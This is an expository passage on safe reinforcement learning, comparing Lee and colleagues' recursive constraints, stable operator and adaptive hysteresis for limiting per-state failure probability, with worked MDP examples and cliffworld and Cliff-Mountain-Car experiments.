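The rule thus allows risk up to the full threshold in later states, and the choice of action in earlier states has to account for that risk. A designer might want this if many runs start in c. If nearly all runs start in a, the rule gives up reward in a, where it matters most. Under the filter, unlike under a risk allowance, there is no reason to take less risk in one state for the sake of an earlier one.

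### Recursive constraints

Lee and colleagues' first remedy is to require an action to pass the current test and all previous ones. In the two-state example, L passes in the first round but fails in the second, so the rule excludes it from then on and the policy remains "always R".

This works when the agent calculates P(s, a; π) accurately in every round. A learning agent usually starts with arbitrary estimates and improves them slowly. If an early estimate for a harmless action happened to be 0.9, the agent would exclude that action forever.

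Lee and colleagues therefore apply the tests over growing horizons instead of successive rounds of learning. Let Pₙ(s, a) be an estimate of the probability of failing within n steps after taking action a in state s. The method works as follows:

1. Start with P₁(s, a), the probability that a leads directly to failure. Exclude every action for which it exceeds θ.
2. Find the policy πₙ with the highest value among those that use only the remaining actions. In a state with no remaining action, πₙ takes the action with the lowest Pₙ(s, a).
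3. Look one step further ahead by computing Pₙ₊₁(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) Pₙ(s′, πₙ(s′)), with a value of 1 for failure states. Exclude every action for which the result exceeds θ.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the horizon reaches N.

The first test doesn't depend on any policy, and each later test depends only on the policy from the previous horizon. A policy therefore can't affect the test that decides whether to keep it, which is the feedback that made the filter alternate. Values still cover the whole run, while the horizon applies only to the failure probability.

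In the two-state example, the estimates for L are 0.70 at horizons 1 and 2, 0.847 at horizons 3 and 4, and 0.878 at horizon 5. The method therefore excludes L at horizon 5 and returns "always R" if N is at least 5. If N is 4, it returns "always L", which keeps the failure probability within 0.85 for four steps but not for the whole run.

The horizon can matter even more when risks build up slowly. If the taxi driver always goes fast, the probability of a crash within n rides is 0.2 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 0.094 for six rides and 0.104 for seven. With θ = 0.1 and N = 6, the driver therefore goes fast forever and eventually crashes with probability 0.2, whereas with N = 7 the driver always goes slow.

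### Why the action sets settle, and what remains uncertain

The sets of allowed actions can only shrink, and a finite MDP has finitely many actions to exclude, so the sets stop changing after some finite horizon. Lee and colleagues (2021) conclude that the policy then converges too, because the remaining problem is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions.

That conclusion is sound if every state keeps at least one allowed action. The best policy for the remaining actions then stays the same (if the agent breaks ties consistently), and Pₙ approaches that policy's true failure probabilities as n grows. No allowed action has exceeded θ in a test, so these probabilities are also at most θ.

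The argument is incomplete if some states have lost all their actions. In those states the agent takes the action with the lowest Pₙ, and these estimates can keep changing. A change there can alter the best action elsewhere, which changes the estimates again. The policy may therefore keep changing even after the sets have settled.

A finite horizon adds another source of uncertainty. To calculate the true n-step failure probability under the latest policy, the agent would have to work backwards through all n steps again at every horizon. The method avoids this by reusing estimates from the previous horizon, which reflect a mixture of earlier policies. Those policies had more actions available and were usually riskier, so the reused estimates are usually too high and make the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

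But Lee and colleagues claim only that this is *typically* the case. Excluding an action can also make the agent behave more dangerously elsewhere. For example, the method may exclude the highest-reward action at a destination because it is too risky. The destination is then less attractive, so a driver at an earlier junction may switch to a road that is riskier but still allowed. At the next horizon, the estimates for states further back may still be based on the old, safer road. If N is that horizon, the method can accept an action whose N-step failure probability is above θ.

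The method can also exclude more actions than necessary. Suppose an action fails a test only because of a dangerous choice later in the run, and the method excludes that later choice at the same horizon. The first action would now be safe, but it remains excluded. Starting with short horizons limits this effect, because for a fixed policy the failure probability never falls as the horizon grows. An action that is acceptable at short horizons therefore stays available while the method identifies dangerous later choices.

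Lee and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a more efficient version that finishes each horizon before starting the next. This version needs to store only the current estimates and sets, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method can find the best policy at each stage.

### The cliffworld experiments

Lee and colleagues compared the naive filter with recursive constraints over the full range of thresholds. They used a cliffworld, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The agent could choose any direction, but with probability 0.5 it moved in a random one instead.

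The naive method used value iteration, which updates the estimates one step at a time instead of evaluating each policy fully. After 50 iterations, it had not converged for a wide range of thresholds around 0.8. It also classified its current policy as safe when the policy's true failure probability exceeded the limit.

The two-state example shows how both problems can occur together. Value iteration chooses L only while L's estimated failure probability is at most 0.85. As the agent keeps choosing L, the estimate rises towards 0.886, but once it passes 0.85, the agent switches to R and the estimate falls again. So L looks safe whenever the agent selects it, and the agent never follows the policy long enough to learn its actual risk.

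Recursive constraints, run for 15 iterations with a horizon of N = 15, showed no such switching and no violations. The policy for each threshold appeared to have converged. The iteration counts don't measure relative speed, since the recursive method keeps separate estimates for 15 horizons and updates all of them in each iteration. The experiment covers a single kind of environment, and Lee and colleagues said further experimental and theoretical work was ongoing.

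### The stable operator

In their 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues instead trace the instability to a mismatch between the filter and their requirement for safe states. The requirement compares a policy only with alternatives that have an equal or lower failure probability. The filter compares it with every action whose failure probability is at most θ, which can be a much larger set. Under "always R", for example, P(s₁) is 0.588. L has a higher risk, 0.82, so the requirement doesn't compare R with L, but the filter does and picks L.

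The stable operator removes the mismatch. Starting from policy π, it chooses as follows:

- In a state with P(s; π) ≤ θ, consider only actions with P(s, a; π) ≤ P(s; π). Take the one with the highest value, and break ties in favor of lower risk.
- In a state with P(s; π) > θ, take the action with the lowest P(s, a; π), and break ties in favor of higher value.

In the two-state example, the operator now leaves "always R" unchanged because L would raise the risk. It changes "always L" to "always R" because s₁ is unsafe and R is the less risky action.

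Lee and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches a fixed point after finitely many rounds in every finite MDP in which all runs end. In both kinds of state, taking the new action once and then following the old policy never raises the failure probability. The same is true of using the new actions throughout, by the improvement argument from unconstrained MDPs, so P(s) never rises in any state and a safe state can't become unsafe.

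Since there are finitely many policies, the failure probabilities eventually stop changing. After that, no round can lower the values, so they settle too. Before then, values can fall, as they do when the agent moves from "always L" to "always R".

This gives the stable operator a guarantee that the filter lacks. If the designer starts with a policy that satisfies the limit in every state, all later policies satisfy it too. The policy that minimizes P in every state is a natural starting point when the uniform constraint can be met.

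But if the agent starts from that policy, P is already as low as possible and can't rise, so the agent can choose only among the safest actions. The result is the best policy the classical shield allows, and θ no longer affects the agent's choices. In the three-action example, the agent stays with the safe action and earns 4, although the middle action would earn 6 and stay within the limit.

Starting from a more rewarding policy doesn't necessarily help. If the operator starts with the risky action, which exceeds θ = 0.1, it switches to the safe action and stays there. It returns the middle action only if it starts there. The naive filter finds the middle action from any starting policy.

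The operator also only partly satisfies the requirements, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. At a fixed point, every unsafe state uses the least risky action given the rest of the policy, which they prove is equivalent to the least-unsafe requirement in the 2023 version. In a safe state, changing only that state's action cannot raise the value without raising the risk. The requirement for safe states is stronger because it also covers policies that differ in several states at once.

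Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 1 without risk or move on to c, where its policy takes the risky action. Moving on has a failure probability of 0.1 and stopping has none, so the stable operator makes the agent stop. In c, the risky action meets θ = 0.1 and has the highest value, so the agent keeps it, and the policy is a fixed point. But an agent that moved on and then took the safe action in c would earn 4, also without risk. The operator can't reach this better policy because it requires changing both actions, and the change in c lowers V(c).

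### Adaptive hysteresis

The stable operator is more cautious than recursive constraints, so Lee and colleagues relax it with adaptive hysteresis. Hysteresis means switching on and off at different levels, as when a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C so that it doesn't keep switching around a single temperature.

Each action in each state has a marker for whether the agent may currently use it. The level that the action has to meet depends on the marker:

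- An allowed action stays allowed as long as P(s, a; π) ≤ θ.
- An excluded action becomes allowed again only if P(s, a; π) is at most the smaller of P(s; π) and θ.

The agent then takes the highest-value allowed action, or the least risky action if none is allowed. The first condition comes from the naive filter and the second from the stable operator. The method is adaptive because the readmission level follows the current policy's failure probability.

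In the two-state example, if both actions are allowed at first, the agent tries L, finds that its failure probability is 0.886 and excludes it. Under "always R", the estimate for L falls to 0.82, which is below θ but above the 0.588 required for readmission, so L stays excluded and the policy stops changing. In the three-action example, the agent excludes the risky action and then takes the middle one. The stable operator would have missed the middle action from most starting policies.

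Unlike under recursive constraints, an excluded action can return, but a mistaken exclusion can still be permanent. Suppose a noisy early estimate puts the risk of the middle action at 0.12 instead of 0.08. The agent excludes it and takes the safe action, which has no risk. Even after the estimate falls to 0.08, the middle action would need a risk of 0 to return.

Hysteresis also doesn't resolve the conflict between a and c. The risky action in c stays allowed because its failure probability is exactly 0.1, and P(a) remains 0.145. Neither condition makes the agent in c account for the danger to runs that start in a.

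Lee and colleagues describe adaptive hysteresis as a heuristic. They claim it is stable in the two-state example, but their convergence proof covers the stable operator, not the heuristic. In their experiments, the heuristic produced less cautious policies than both the stable operator and recursive constraints. It also came closer to meeting the monotonicity requirement than recursive constraints did, since loosening the threshold was less likely to make the policy more cautious somewhere. These results don't guarantee monotonicity in general.

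They also combined hysteresis with Q-learning in a continuous task called Cliff-Mountain-Car. A weak car has to drive out of a valley, and each step incurs a penalty of 1. The goal is at the right-hand edge of the track, just before a cliff, and the car falls off if it arrives at more than half its maximum speed. Random noise affects the speed at every step. The agent can accelerate left or right or do neither, and its failure probability may be at most θ = 0.3.

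Position and speed are continuous, so exact tables are impossible here. The agent estimated each action's value, failure probability and marker as weighted sums of 4,096 features. The marker became a number that changed gradually, which made a single noisy estimate less likely to exclude an action. An action was allowed when its marker was above 0.5. All weights started at zero, so every action initially appeared to have no risk.

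Training lasted a million runs, with random exploration at a rate of 10%. Lee and colleagues conclude from this that adaptive hysteresis can work with function approximation. The limit applies to the learned policy, and the rule doesn't protect the car during training, when the agent is still discovering which speeds are dangerous.

### Other approaches to limits in every state

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports similar instability under stricter constraints, which must hold at every step. Both reward and violations oscillate during training, and the paper attributes this to the lack of guarantees for intermediate policies. For failure probabilities, the stable operator provides such a guarantee when it starts from a feasible policy, but it never accepts more risk.

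Zhou and colleagues also impose constraints in all reachable states, but their method, Objective Suppression, adaptively suppresses the reward-maximizing objectives instead of filtering actions by a threshold. It is designed for tasks with several safety constraints, where an action can satisfy one limit and violate another.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions using a fixed threshold in every state. The same action can carry different risks in different contexts, especially when the environment changes over time, so a fixed limit may be too strict in some and too weak in others. The proposed mechanism converts a cumulative safety budget into per-state limits that adapt while the agent runs.

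Both errors can occur even in an environment that never changes. With θ = 0.1 in every state, recursive constraints are too strict for the taxi driver, who is never allowed to go fast, and the filtering rule is too weak in c, where the agent uses up the whole limit.
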